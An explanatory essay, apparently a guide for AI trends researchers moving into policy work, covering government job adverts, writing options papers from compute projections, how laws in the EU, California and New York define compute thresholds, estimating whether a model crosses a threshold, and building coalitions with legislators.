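Employers have to choose whom to pay, so their job adverts are some evidence of which skills they value. Epoch AI described its research jobs in *Researcher, Consultations* (October 2025) and *Senior Researcher* (2026). On the government side, the UK AI Security Institute advertised two advisory jobs in 2026, *Strategy Lead* and *Strategy & Delivery Adviser*. The European Commission (2026) wanted a policy officer for AI in science. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wanted staff for its Frontier Assessment team and a manager for its partnerships with AI companies. The table lists the jobs roughly from the most research to the least.

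| Job | Research and estimation | Advice and coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Senior Researcher | Estimates and forecasts from limited information, checks on companies' claims, coding | Some work with clients |
| Epoch AI, Consultations | Similar estimates and checks, sometimes within a day | Written answers with "actionable takeaways" |
| CAISI, Frontier Assessment | New ways to evaluate AI, tracking its spread and strategic competition | Briefings |
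| European Commission, policy officer | Foresight | Policy design, coordination with other departments |
| CAISI, partnerships manager | Enough expertise to be a technical authority | Negotiating partnerships, reaching consensus on disputed technical matters |
| AI Security Institute, Strategy Lead | Quick understanding of technical material | Advice to ministers, relationships, knowledge of central government |
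| AI Security Institute, Strategy & Delivery Adviser | Ability to follow a study without being a researcher | Running projects, building partnerships, drafting policy reports |

The contrast is sharpest between Epoch's Senior Researcher and the Institute's Strategy Lead roles. Epoch wants people who can estimate quantities from limited information and reason clearly about uncertainty, and it doesn't ask for any knowledge of government. The Institute wants a "seasoned Whitehall operator", someone who can get things done in British central government. Only one of its nine essential criteria concerns technical material, which the applicant must be able to understand and summarize, and none requires producing an estimate.

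The selection test follows the same pattern. Applicants write a ministerial briefing of up to two pages on an AI issue, then explain the judgments behind it. The Institute encourages them to use AI and asks which model and prompts they chose. Assessors look for clear explanation, political and security context, and a structure that suits senior decision-makers. A trends researcher could explain the issue clearly and still fail on context and structure. The Institute's parent department also set a written exercise for a more junior job, according to DSIT's *Transformative AI Engagement Officer*.

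Epoch and the Institute both want people who learn quickly and write clearly. Epoch's consultations job comes closest to advising, since a client may ask whether a company's claim is credible and expect an answer the next day. Someone who has done that work has practice with short deadlines that academic researchers rarely face.

Government bodies seem to hire different people to estimate and to advise. The Institute warns applicants for the Strategy & Delivery job that it may not suit them if they want to do research themselves, because they would work alongside a research team. The European Commission expects about 40 openings in the AI Office in 2027 and is recruiting technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals separately. In a December 2024 call, it sought policy officers who could prepare briefings and navigate political challenges, and legal officers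 with at least three years' experience in EU digital law.

A researcher who wants to keep estimating could therefore look for a job like CAISI's Frontier Assessment role, which involves tracking AI and briefing officials on it. CAISI was recruiting for it under special rules for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. It used the same wording for the partnerships job, for which it wanted a social scientist, so the rules aren't strong evidence of demand for quantitative skills.

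Job adverts describe what employers want. They don't show who got the job or what made that person good at it, and seven adverts can't represent a whole field. They do show how much two jobs can differ when both involve explaining AI trends to governments.

### Which habits carry over

No study has tested whether officials who work on AI policy value a trends researcher's analytical habits, so the judgments below rest on evidence about other officials and a fair amount of inference.

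The habit of tracing a number to its source carries over to policy advising unchanged. Reliability is one of the factors Oliver and colleagues found most often, and Epoch's users value being able to cite its figures. The DeepSeek episode shows how much can go wrong when nobody checks what a number covers. The range of sources differs, however. In TRIP's survey, 70% of officials rated classified reports very important to their work, compared with 42% for think-tank reports and 19% for journal articles. An adviser inside government may have to rely on a figure that can't appear in a public document, which makes it even more important to keep a private record of where it came from.

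Breaking a problem into factors transfers to policy advising if the adviser shows little of the working. Nearly half of the officials in TRIP's survey considered abstraction a very significant obstacle, and a page of multiplied assumptions will look abstract to many readers. But the working is valuable in conversation. At an event like Evidence Week, someone who has estimated a data center's power, chips and cost separately can answer questions about the electricity grid and competition with China that someone who memorized only the final figure can't. No study measures this benefit directly, so the case for it rests on Wymes's account and common sense.

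Advisers also need to adapt how they project trends. Officials seem to want help with new problems, since 47% of those in TRIP's survey thought it very important to consult academic research when solving one, compared with 26% when evaluating a policy's impact. The Commission's request for foresight also suggests this. But officials can't tell from a growth rate alone when to act. The adviser should convert it into a date, such as the date when a given number of companies will pass a threshold, and compare that with how long the government needs to respond. A trend can also correct an impression that news coverage creates. Wei warned that each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total change over several releases is large.

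Doubting projections is the analytical habit most likely to get in an adviser's way. Timing was a barrier in 42 of the studies Oliver and colleagues reviewed, and spending another week on a trend line may do more harm than good. A long list of caveats also uses up the minute Wei thinks an official has. Yet doubts can be extremely useful when raised early. Heim's commentary on DeepSeek came out while people were still deciding what the model meant for export controls. An adviser should probably keep the researcher's habit of doubting but set a deadline for it, and report only the doubts that could change the decision.

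According to the experiments on how people read uncertainty, the habit of giving a range carries over to policy advising, with some changes to its form. Officials also seem willing to think in probabilities. In *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) asked officials whether China would use military force against Taiwan within a year. About half were offered the answers yes, no or don't know, and 75% of those who answered said no. The others used a scale from 0 to 100, and 73% of them put the chance at 10% or more. Nearly the same share of each group answered, so the scale doesn't seem to have put anyone off. It also revealed a perceived risk that a plain "no" would have hidden. However, only 8% of the officials contacted took part, and they may be unusually patient with numbers.

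Neutrality is the most complicated habit, because it includes both being fair with evidence and declining to recommend anything. Fairness carries over to policy advising unchanged. Oliver and colleagues cite three studies in which officials placed more value on researchers who were clearly non-partisan. In comments that Avey and Desch collected, officials complained about "agenda-driven" studies and research that starts from its conclusion. Olvera's praise for Epoch suggests that a reputation for being non-partisan also helps in AI policy, where many organizations have known positions.

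But officials also use research to support a policy, not only to find out what is true. In TRIP's survey, 80% thought it at least somewhat important to seek out academic work as external support for a policy. An earlier review that Oliver and colleagues updated found that evidence was more likely to be used if it confirmed current policy. Support from a neutral source is especially attractive because it looks independent. An adviser with a reputation for fairness should expect colleagues to ask for a number that supports a decision they have already made.

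Declining to recommend anything can hinder an adviser, and most officials don't expect it of outsiders. In the 2022 survey, 72% thought think-tank researchers should contribute through public advocacy, though only about a third approved of lobbying. The earlier review also listed clear recommendations among the things that helped. Recommendations can also change minds. TRIP told officials that 52%, 74% or 93% of international relations experts had concluded that a policy would benefit the United States, choosing the figure at random. The share who said this made them more likely to support the policy rose from 27% to 56% to 77%. The question didn't name the policy, though, and a real one would have opponents.

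The Institute's Strategy Lead has to advocate for the organization's position on security to the rest of government. Epoch can leave advocacy to others, which helps it keep the trust of people who disagree. Advisers have to take a side, but they can keep their estimates separate from their recommendations, so that a minister who rejects a recommendation can still rely on the estimate.

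## Turning an estimate into advice and legal text

An adviser has to write a recommendation so that a minister can use it to make a decision and, if it becomes law, companies and courts can apply it. Trends research gives little practice in writing for either purpose. A trends report ends with a finding, while an options paper recommends a choice and a legal clause sets an enforceable duty.

### From a trends report to an options paper

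Epoch AI's projection of how many models will pass 10²⁶ FLOP is a good example because it is already relevant to regulation. The table compares its parts with those of an options paper on the same subject.

| Part | Trends report | Options paper |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The finding that model counts will rise quickly | The decision, and the date by which the minister has to make it |
| Scope | Which models are notable enough to include | Which models the law would cover, and what the minister has the power to change |
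| Method | Six inputs, three of which vary between scenarios | A sentence, with the working in an annex |
| Alternatives | Scenarios, or what the world might do | Options, or what the government might do |
| Uncertainty | Intervals and a sensitivity analysis | What would change the recommendation |
| Costs | Usually none | Money, staff, parliamentary time and likely opponents |
| Ending | Limitations and further research | A recommendation and the next step |

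The alternatives are the easiest part to get wrong. Each option has to be something the government can do. A researcher may mistakenly relabel conservative, median and aggressive scenarios as options A, B and C, but a minister can't choose how much companies will invest. The scenarios are useful for testing the options. Testing three options against three scenarios gives nine outcomes, and much of the adviser's work is deciding which two or three the minister needs to see.

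Options papers usually include the option of doing nothing. Trends researchers are well placed to write that part, since most projections describe what will happen if nobody intervenes.

### The Swift Centre's competition

In February 2026 the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting launched a competition that separated forecasting from advising. The Centre supplied five forecasts, on subjects including AI agents, jobs and autonomous weapons, along with a four-page template similar to the papers political leaders receive. Entrants had to set out the main options for a particular leader and recommend one.

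The competition drew 29 submissions, or nearly six per forecast. The judges had backgrounds in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy. The organizer singled out four entries, including one on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market and one on British military doctrine for autonomous weapons. Writing either would require knowing things about a particular government that aren't in any forecast.

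The organizer believes that finished advice or draft legislation achieves more than another report, but the competition didn't test this. Nobody wrote a conventional report on the same forecasts for comparison, and judges rather than ministers graded the papers. When announcing the results, the organizer was still planning to pass the best papers to decision-makers.

The organizer's successes with finished drafts are hard to interpret without knowing how many drafts went nowhere. The organizer also believes think tanks often owe their influence more to being close to power than to the quality of their reports, and a minister might adopt a draft for the same reason. The experiment with Brazilian mayors offers some indirect support for finished drafts, because it had a control group and gave officials a specific policy they could copy, but it didn't compare formats either.

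### A trend finding rewritten

The following paper is an illustration. The country, the bill and the staffing figures are invented, and only the projected counts for 10²⁶ FLOP come from Epoch.

> To the Minister for Technology: We need your decision by Thursday, before the committee meets, on whether to change the compute threshold in the AI bill. The bill requires developers to register any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The new agency has money for 15 officials, who can supervise about 60 models. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models worldwide at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, so the agency will probably run out of staff in 2028. The 2030 figure could be as low as 61 or as high as 528. **Option A** is to keep the threshold. The agency would then need about 59 officials by 2030, and possibly 132, and the finance ministry will object. **Option B** is to raise it to 10²⁷ now.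 The agency would need about 25 officials by 2030, but the law would miss many of today's strongest models. **Option C** is to keep the threshold but let the minister raise it by order. The agency could manage with 15 officials if ministers act in time, but Parliament may resist giving up control, and companies will find it harder to plan. We recommend Option C, with a review by the end of 2027, or sooner if the register reaches 50 models. If you agree, we will send instructions to the government's lawyers on Friday.

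The paper describes the trend in two sentences and converts it into a year and a number of staff. The range of 61 to 528 doesn't change the recommendation, but it is the reason for the early review at 50 models. Another adviser could recommend Option A or B from the same figures, for instance if they believed that ministers never use powers like the one in Option C.

Option B needed an estimate of the number of models above 10²⁷ FLOP, which a trends researcher can produce quickly. If the compute of the largest training runs grows 4.6x a year, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so the number of models above 10²⁷ should follow the number above 10²⁶ with about that delay. That gives roughly 85 models in 2030, or about 100 after allowing for the growing number of models overall. At four models per official, Option B would need about 25 officials.

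### What a threshold clause has to settle

If the minister agrees, someone has to turn "10²⁶ FLOP" into a clause that a court could apply. The drafters have to settle at least six things:

- which operations count toward the total
- whether later training by the same developer adds to it
- how to treat models that another company modifies, or that learn from a larger model's output
- who makes the estimate, and how accurate it must be
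- when they have to make it
- who can change the figure

The table compares four attempts. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller, more specialized dataset. Distillation means training a model to imitate a larger one, often called its parent.

| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Money test | Later training and derived models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with 2025 guidelines | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | The developer's later training adds to the total. Another company that modifies the model takes on duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute. |
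| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ operations | Training cost above $100 million | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ operations creates another covered model. |
| New York RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Compute cost above $100 million | Distilling a covered model creates another if the compute costs over $5 million. |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications add to the total. |

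According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations". Chips can also calculate with whole numbers, so without the word "integer", a developer might argue that whole-number arithmetic didn't count.

The EU's law contains much less detail about counting, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide it. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, although they aren't binding on companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

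The Commission accepts both direct methods that Epoch uses, multiplying chips by time and counting operations. It counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. Developers should include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, such as that used to generate private synthetic data (training text that another model wrote). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and publicly available synthetic data.

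It also excludes calculations repeated to save memory. Some developers discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them later. This can raise the work from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8, so a developer that used the total measured on its chips might report a third too much.

A worked example in the guidelines shows how one assumption can determine whether a model is above a threshold. Training an image model for 200,000 hours on A100 chips takes about 1.1×10²³ FLOP, just above the 10²³ that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. The calculation assumes 50% utilization. At 30%, the total would be 6.5×10²², below the threshold. The developer should know its utilization, but an outsider checking the estimate probably wouldn't.

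### Models that come from other models

It was unclear whether GPT-5's compute should include the training of any larger model that had generated some of its training data. The Commission doesn't count the larger model's training, but it does count the compute used to generate private data with that model.

Suppose a company used 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train a parent model with 280 billion active parameters. The parent generates 5 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.8×10²⁴ FLOP, and training a model with 30 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 9×10²³. The smaller model's total is 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU threshold, but adding the parent's training would bring it to about 2.4×10²⁵, well over. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 dealt with this by covering distilled models separately.

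When another company modifies a model, the Commission sets the threshold as a proportion of the original model's training compute, because fine-tuning on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger. SB 1047's fixed threshold would have treated a modest change to a huge model the same as a drastic change to a smaller one.

The proportion is hard to apply when the original developer keeps its compute secret. If the original model used 9×10²⁵ FLOP, a company that modifies it with 2×10²⁵ FLOP stays below the limit of 3×10²⁵. But if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the legal threshold instead, or 3.3×10²⁴, and the company would take on the duties. A good estimate of the original model's training compute could therefore change the company's legal position. It's unclear whether an estimate accurate only to within a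 factor of three would be good enough.

### Who estimates, and when

The Commission leaves the estimate to the developer, who may use any method that, in its best judgment, is accurate to within 30%. The developer must also document its assumptions. SB 53 prescribes no method or margin of error.

A margin of 30% is much tighter than the factor of three that Epoch allows for its best estimates, but any report between about 7.7×10²⁴ and 1.4×10²⁵ FLOP could still fall on either side of the threshold. For example, a developer that reports 8×10²⁴ FLOP may have used as much as 1.04×10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The Commission also asks for two significant figures, as in 2.3×10²⁵, although the second digit means very little at that margin.

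Developers have to make the estimate before the main training run, since they plan and reserve computing power in advance. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. If they expect the model to stay below the threshold, they have to keep monitoring its total training compute, even after release. A model trained with 8×10²⁴ FLOP would reach the threshold if further training added 25% to that total.

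The Commission treats everything a developer does after the main training run as part of the same model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would therefore count as one model, as they do in Epoch's projection. Researchers who want their counts to be useful to a regulator should check that they count models the way the regulator does, because a database that listed each version separately would overstate the number of models under EU supervision.

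Legal drafting also requires tedious checking that trends research seldom calls for. Several passages in the Commission's text of July 18, 2025 cite paragraph 60 for the one-third rule, which is in paragraph 63. The text also cites paragraph 115 for the definition of training compute, which is in paragraph 118. These errors do little harm in nonbinding guidance, but a wrong cross-reference in a statute could give a company grounds to dispute a duty.

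### Tests based on cost

A legal threshold based on cost is no easier to apply than one based on a count of operations, as GPT-4 shows. Its cost was between about $40 million and $800 million, depending on what the figure included. A law for models that "cost $100 million to train" would therefore apply to GPT-4 under some definitions of cost but not others.

SB 1047's drafters avoided most of this ambiguity by specifying which prices to use, on what date, and who calculates the cost. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the cost was the average market price of the training compute on the cloud when training began, as reasonably assessed by the developer. For GPT-4, this would be about $80 million.

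A trends researcher would notice that if a law combines a compute threshold with a cost test, falling computing prices can change which models it covers. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. If computation per dollar improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, that cost falls below $100 million after about a year. From then on, the cost test would determine which models the law covered, and the amount of compute a developer could use without being covered would rise by about 38% a year. That may be a sensible way to keep a law up to date, but legislators should choose it knowingly. A chip shortage would have the opposite effect, since higher rental prices would bring smaller models under the law.

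New York and California have both moved away from tests based on compute spending. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that SB 53, unlike SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, had no dollar threshold at that stage. The final law has a $500 million threshold, but it applies to the company's revenue. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains that this includes the revenue of affiliates, potentially including major investors. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, legislators had agreed to amend it to resemble California's law, replacing the compute spending test with a revenue test.

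Revenue is easier to verify than training cost because companies already keep accounts of it. But revenue doesn't measure anything about the model, and a company with little revenue could train a dangerous one. The California Legislature acknowledged this in the findings of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), writing that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may require further legislation.

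Members of Congress haven't settled on one approach either. A July bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, according to James's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced that month, set different duties for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, so the definition of an advanced model would have large consequences.

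### Keeping the figure current

EU legislators chose the 10²⁵ threshold in 2023 and let the Commission change it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, so that a change wouldn't require a new law. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

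Giving an agency the power to update a figure evidently doesn't mean it will do so quickly. In April, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and the European Commission still hadn't committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The consolidated text of July 27 still gives 10²⁵ (European Commission, *Article 51*). A week later, the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

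The Act softens the effect of an outdated threshold. Passing 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model is among the most advanced, and the developer can try to rebut it with evidence such as benchmark scores. Since the standard for "most advanced" rises as the best models improve, the developer of a model just over the threshold should have a stronger case each year. But the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and each case takes up officials' time.

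California's legislators kept the power to change the number in SB 53. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, starting in 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

Whoever updates a threshold has to choose which trend it should follow. If the EU threshold had grown as fast as the largest training runs, at 5x a year, it would have passed 5×10²⁶ in two and a half years and exempted most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. A threshold tied to the compute of the best-performing models would have risen much more slowly.

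The same question came up in Washington in October 2026 over a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticized the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The technology investor David Sacks objected that the draft's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

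An adviser can roughly check Sacks's "eventually". At the earlier prices, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford. In five years it might cost about $3 million. So Sacks is probably right about the direction, though most startups may not want a training run even if they can afford one. Anthropic's own models also justify its concern about a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. An adviser could present both points and show how a revenue test would change the list of companies covered.

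### An estimate near the threshold

Suppose a regulator's staff estimate that a model used 8×10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval of a factor of three either way, and the legal threshold is 10²⁶. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

σ = ln 3 / 1.645 ≈ 0.668

On a natural log scale, the threshold is ln(10/8), or 0.223, above the estimate. That gap is 0.334 standard deviations, so the model has about a 37% chance of being over the threshold.

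A 37% probability is too low to show that the developer broke the law, even where a court asks only whether something is more likely than not. It may still be enough to justify a letter asking for the figure. If failing to ask about a covered model is k times as bad as bothering a developer whose model isn't covered, the regulator should write when the probability exceeds 1/(1 + k). At 37%, the regulator should write if k is above about 1.7. Since a letter is a small burden, most regulators would probably send it.

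If the developer also reports 8×10²⁵, but with a 90% interval of only 30% either way, the chance of being over the threshold falls to about 8%. The regulator then has to decide whether to believe the developer. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, pointed out that governments had no way to verify whether a company was training a large model. The paper mentions proposals for chips that would report or limit the number of computations they perform.

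An outside estimate is more useful for models far from the threshold. If the estimate has an uncertainty of a factor of three either way, the regulator can be 95% sure that a model is over 10²⁶ only if the estimate is at least 3×10²⁶, and that it is under only if the estimate is at most 3.3×10²⁵. The range between these two values spans a factor of nine. At 5x growth a year, the largest training runs take about 16 months to cross that range, so a regulator that relied on outside estimates could be unsure about the leading models for more than a year.

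Regulators can also use these estimates for planning. If ten models each have a 37% chance of being over the threshold, the regulator should expect to supervise about four. If the errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one model is over. If the estimates share a mistake, such as the wrong utilization for a popular chip, the 99% would be too high, but the expected number would still be 3.7 as long as each 37% was sound.

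Drafters can also write a law so that less depends on the estimate. The Commission can request information from a developer, and it can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer fails to notify it about a model over the threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the developer. SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone, so a dispute over the estimate matters more in California.

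### Chips made to fit the rule

The 37% figure reflects only the error in the estimate, not the possibility that a developer knows the threshold and deliberately stays below it. American export controls show how quickly companies can respond to a numerical limit.

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that computed very fast and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within months, as 80,000 Hours recounts, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a new chip that complied. This chip, the A800, was an A100 with its data rate cut to 400 gigabytes a second and its computing speed unchanged. Nvidia later modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3.

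Someone who knew how customers used Nvidia's chips and asked how the company would respond to the rule could have predicted the A800, because the cheapest way to comply was to change the specification that mattered least to buyers. A trend line of chip performance from September 2022 would not have helped, because nobody had a reason to build such a chip before the rule existed.

When a rule joins two conditions with "and", a company can avoid it by failing to meet either one. SB 1047 joined its compute and cost tests this way, and SB 53's heaviest duties likewise apply only to large companies with large models. Replacing "and" with "or" would prevent this kind of avoidance, but would also cover companies that legislators never meant to regulate.

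A year later the government dropped the data-rate condition and based the rule on computing speed, including speed relative to the chip's area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which computes much more slowly but has fast memory, so it runs trained models well. Companies could also use restricted chips remotely through cloud services. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close that gap.

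Before the law passes, drafters of a compute threshold can look for similar responses by asking, for each term in the clause, what a developer's cheapest way around it would be and how much risk would remain. A developer might stop training at 9×10²⁵ FLOP, distill a large model into a smaller one, or let the finished model spend more computation on each answer, which doesn't count toward a training threshold. Stopping early may reduce the risk a little, but spending more computation on each answer could make the model as capable as one over the threshold.

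Such responses also change the data researchers use. If several developers released models at 9×10²⁵ FLOP in the year after a 10²⁶ threshold took effect, a trend line through those models would show training compute leveling off. An adviser who didn't know about the law might conclude that companies were running out of chips or money.

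## Building coalitions and working inside institutions

Even a well-drafted threshold clause has no effect until the people with the power to pass it do so. An adviser has to know who those people are, when they can act, who else might support the clause and what they will want in return. Trends researchers can succeed in their own field without learning any of this.

### Technicians, politicians and entrepreneurs

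Arnold Meltsner interviewed policy analysts in Washington for *Policy Analysts in the Bureaucracy* (1976) and sorted them by analytical and political skill. Technicians are good at analysis but not at politics, politicians are the reverse, and entrepreneurs are good at both.

The hypothetical options paper on the compute threshold needs all three. A technician, as most trends researchers are at first, can project how many models the law will cover. A politician knows that the finance ministry will object to paying for more officials. An entrepreneur would use both the projection and the likely objection to design an option that might survive, and would probably talk to the finance ministry before writing anything.

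Technical work was the most common role in Meltsner's time, but that may have changed. In *Policy analysts in the bureaucracy revisited*, Howlett and Wellstead (2011) report that later studies found little sign that technicians predominate. They also found policy work in the Canadian government more varied than Meltsner's types suggest. Capano, Cavalieri and Pritoni (2024) surveyed top officials in Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain and found three other types: political generalists, legal advisers and managers. The survey left out junior analysts, but it suggests that people who remain technicians will find fewer suitable jobs as they become more senior.

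### Policy windows

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why a proposal can go nowhere for years and then pass within weeks. Kingdon described three largely separate streams: the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change creates a chance to act. Someone then has to connect the problem, a proposal and the political opportunity before the window closes. Kingdon called the people who do this, inside or outside government, policy entrepreneurs.

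Trends researchers start in the problem stream, because officials often notice a problem through an indicator, such as a rising cost. The researchers usually have no proposal ready and little influence on the politics.

Some policy windows open on a known date, such as California's yearly review of SB 53, and a researcher can have a projection ready for them. Election dates are also known in advance. Covington's *Why Bother Lobbying This Year* (2026), by a former congressional staffer, advises using a quiet year to prepare for a busier one. Members of Congress tend to renew their support for a bill they have already vetted, so a co-sponsor recruited when nothing is passing is still useful later. The article also suggests getting to know members of the minority party, who may chair committees after the next election. Covington is a law firm with a lobbying practice, so it has a reason to say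 that no year is wasted, but the advice fits Kingdon's account.

Other windows open without warning. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, describes one in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos model had drawn political attention to AI's use in cyberattacks. CeSIA tried to use that attention but was too slow and made mistakes. Officials took cyberattacks more seriously but didn't become more concerned about the related risk of losing control of AI, and some asked whether the model was just hype.

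### Fifty to seventy meetings in 2023

In May and June 2023 Akash, who was working with the Center for AI Safety and had little policy experience, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. Akash and hath discuss the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. A short mass email got many of the meetings, because staff were eager to learn about AI. They asked basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones.

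They also asked for draft legislation, and Akash had none. Akash regretted not having several other things:

- a one-page summary, which Akash began carrying only halfway through
- a shorter version of a policy submission that ran to more than 20 pages
- business cards
- a written explanation of the plan for colleagues in AI safety, some of whom heard rumors that Akash was acting alone

About a tenth of the offices were considering introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Akash found roughly four staffers who cared a great deal about extinction risk and could help advance a bill, or one for every 12 to 18 meetings. Akash thinks most of the trip's value came from finding them.

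After a reader pointed out that the account never mentioned committees or their chairs, Akash explained how they matter. A bill goes to one or more committees, and the chair of each decides whether to take it up. It also needs a member who treats it as a priority, since many bills fail because nobody pushes them. If it gets through committee, party leaders largely decide whether the full House or Senate will vote on it.

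AI has no committee of its own, so an AI bill may go to several, and any of them can block it. If two committees each have a 30% chance of approving the bill and decide independently, it has a 9% chance of passing both. Any trends researcher could do that calculation, but they would first need to know which committees will get the bill.

Rank within an office matters too. According to Statecraft, a newsletter about how government works, a legislative director oversees the staff who prepare bills, letters to agencies and voting recommendations. Akash mostly met people one or two levels below the director.

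### Later accounts

Thomas Hochman, who works on energy and permitting, moved to Washington right after college and published his lessons in *One Year in DC* (Foundation for American Innovation, May 2025). He writes that policy has no efficient market, so a huge problem may have nobody working on it while many people work on a minor one. He also found that congressional staff vary enormously in quality. A good staffer who likes an idea will look for co-sponsors and work out where it fits in the legislative process, which a newcomer can't easily do alone.

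Hochman's most encouraging lesson for trends researchers is that dull work gets results. He spent months phoning state environmental agencies to find out how they used flexible permits. By his account, this led to an executive order, a new law and several other bills. The work resembled Epoch's data collection, but Hochman was collecting facts for a particular legal change. Heim, who finished a first year in Washington at about the same time, similarly concluded that technical people can change policy with the right analysis and a workable legal route.

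The newest detailed account, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers more than 150 meetings in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026. García Martínez works for ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The team started with no contacts in Parliament and had trouble getting its first ten supporters. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and recruiting became easier.

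One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez's explanation of the risk to ask what a single politician could do about it. García Martínez initially lacked a good answer, and now brings up next steps much earlier. Before a short meeting that was already late, a politician offered to get coffee. García Martínez declined, but a colleague accepted and explained afterward that visitors who rush through their points and leave seem to be selling something.

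### Allies, concessions and losers

People can support the same measure for different reasons. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First suggests that economic worries may get people interested in the risk of extinction. An estimate can attract different allies in the same way. If a planned data center needs 138 MW, a grid operator may worry about capacity, residents about their bills, and a security official about whether China can build faster. The adviser can discuss a different consequence with each, but has to give them all the same number and the same uncertainty. García Martínez warns that politicians stop trusting someone whose message changes with the audience.

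Allies will also want to change the text. García Martínez recommends deciding beforehand which parts are essential, and gives the example of a carbon pricing advocate who prefers a tax but might accept tradable permits. For a compute threshold, an adviser might insist that developers report their most powerful models but give way on the exact figure. Trends researchers can help by estimating the effect of each concession, such as the number of models that a higher threshold would leave out.

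It can be hard to tell which concessions are necessary. When ControlAI showed its campaign statement to some politicians and staff, they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Over 100 parliamentarians have since supported the statement. García Martínez now asks how many people a piece of feedback came from, as a trends researcher would.

According to the head of CeSIA, about ten civil society groups sent a joint submission to an international consultation without naming a single AI risk, because they feared officials would dismiss it if they did. Most of the groups had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI. CeSIA argued for naming the risks, and after two weeks of indecision it declined to sign and sent its own submission. The vague text may have been the right choice for that audience, since nobody has compared how officials responded to the two submissions.

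Any final text will leave some people worse off. For example, an adviser who recommends a lower threshold is asking more companies to pay for compliance. It probably helps if the adviser tells those companies before the decision, lets them check the estimate, and reports their objections fairly to the minister. They may still oppose the recommendation, but they will have less reason to call the numbers rigged.

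### How much political skill the jobs need

Two guides for people with technical backgrounds seem to disagree about how much political skill matters. 80,000 Hours says policy work puts equal weight on political and bureaucratic skills. *Techies Wanted* argues that most of the roles it covers require neither an extensive political background nor unusually good social skills.

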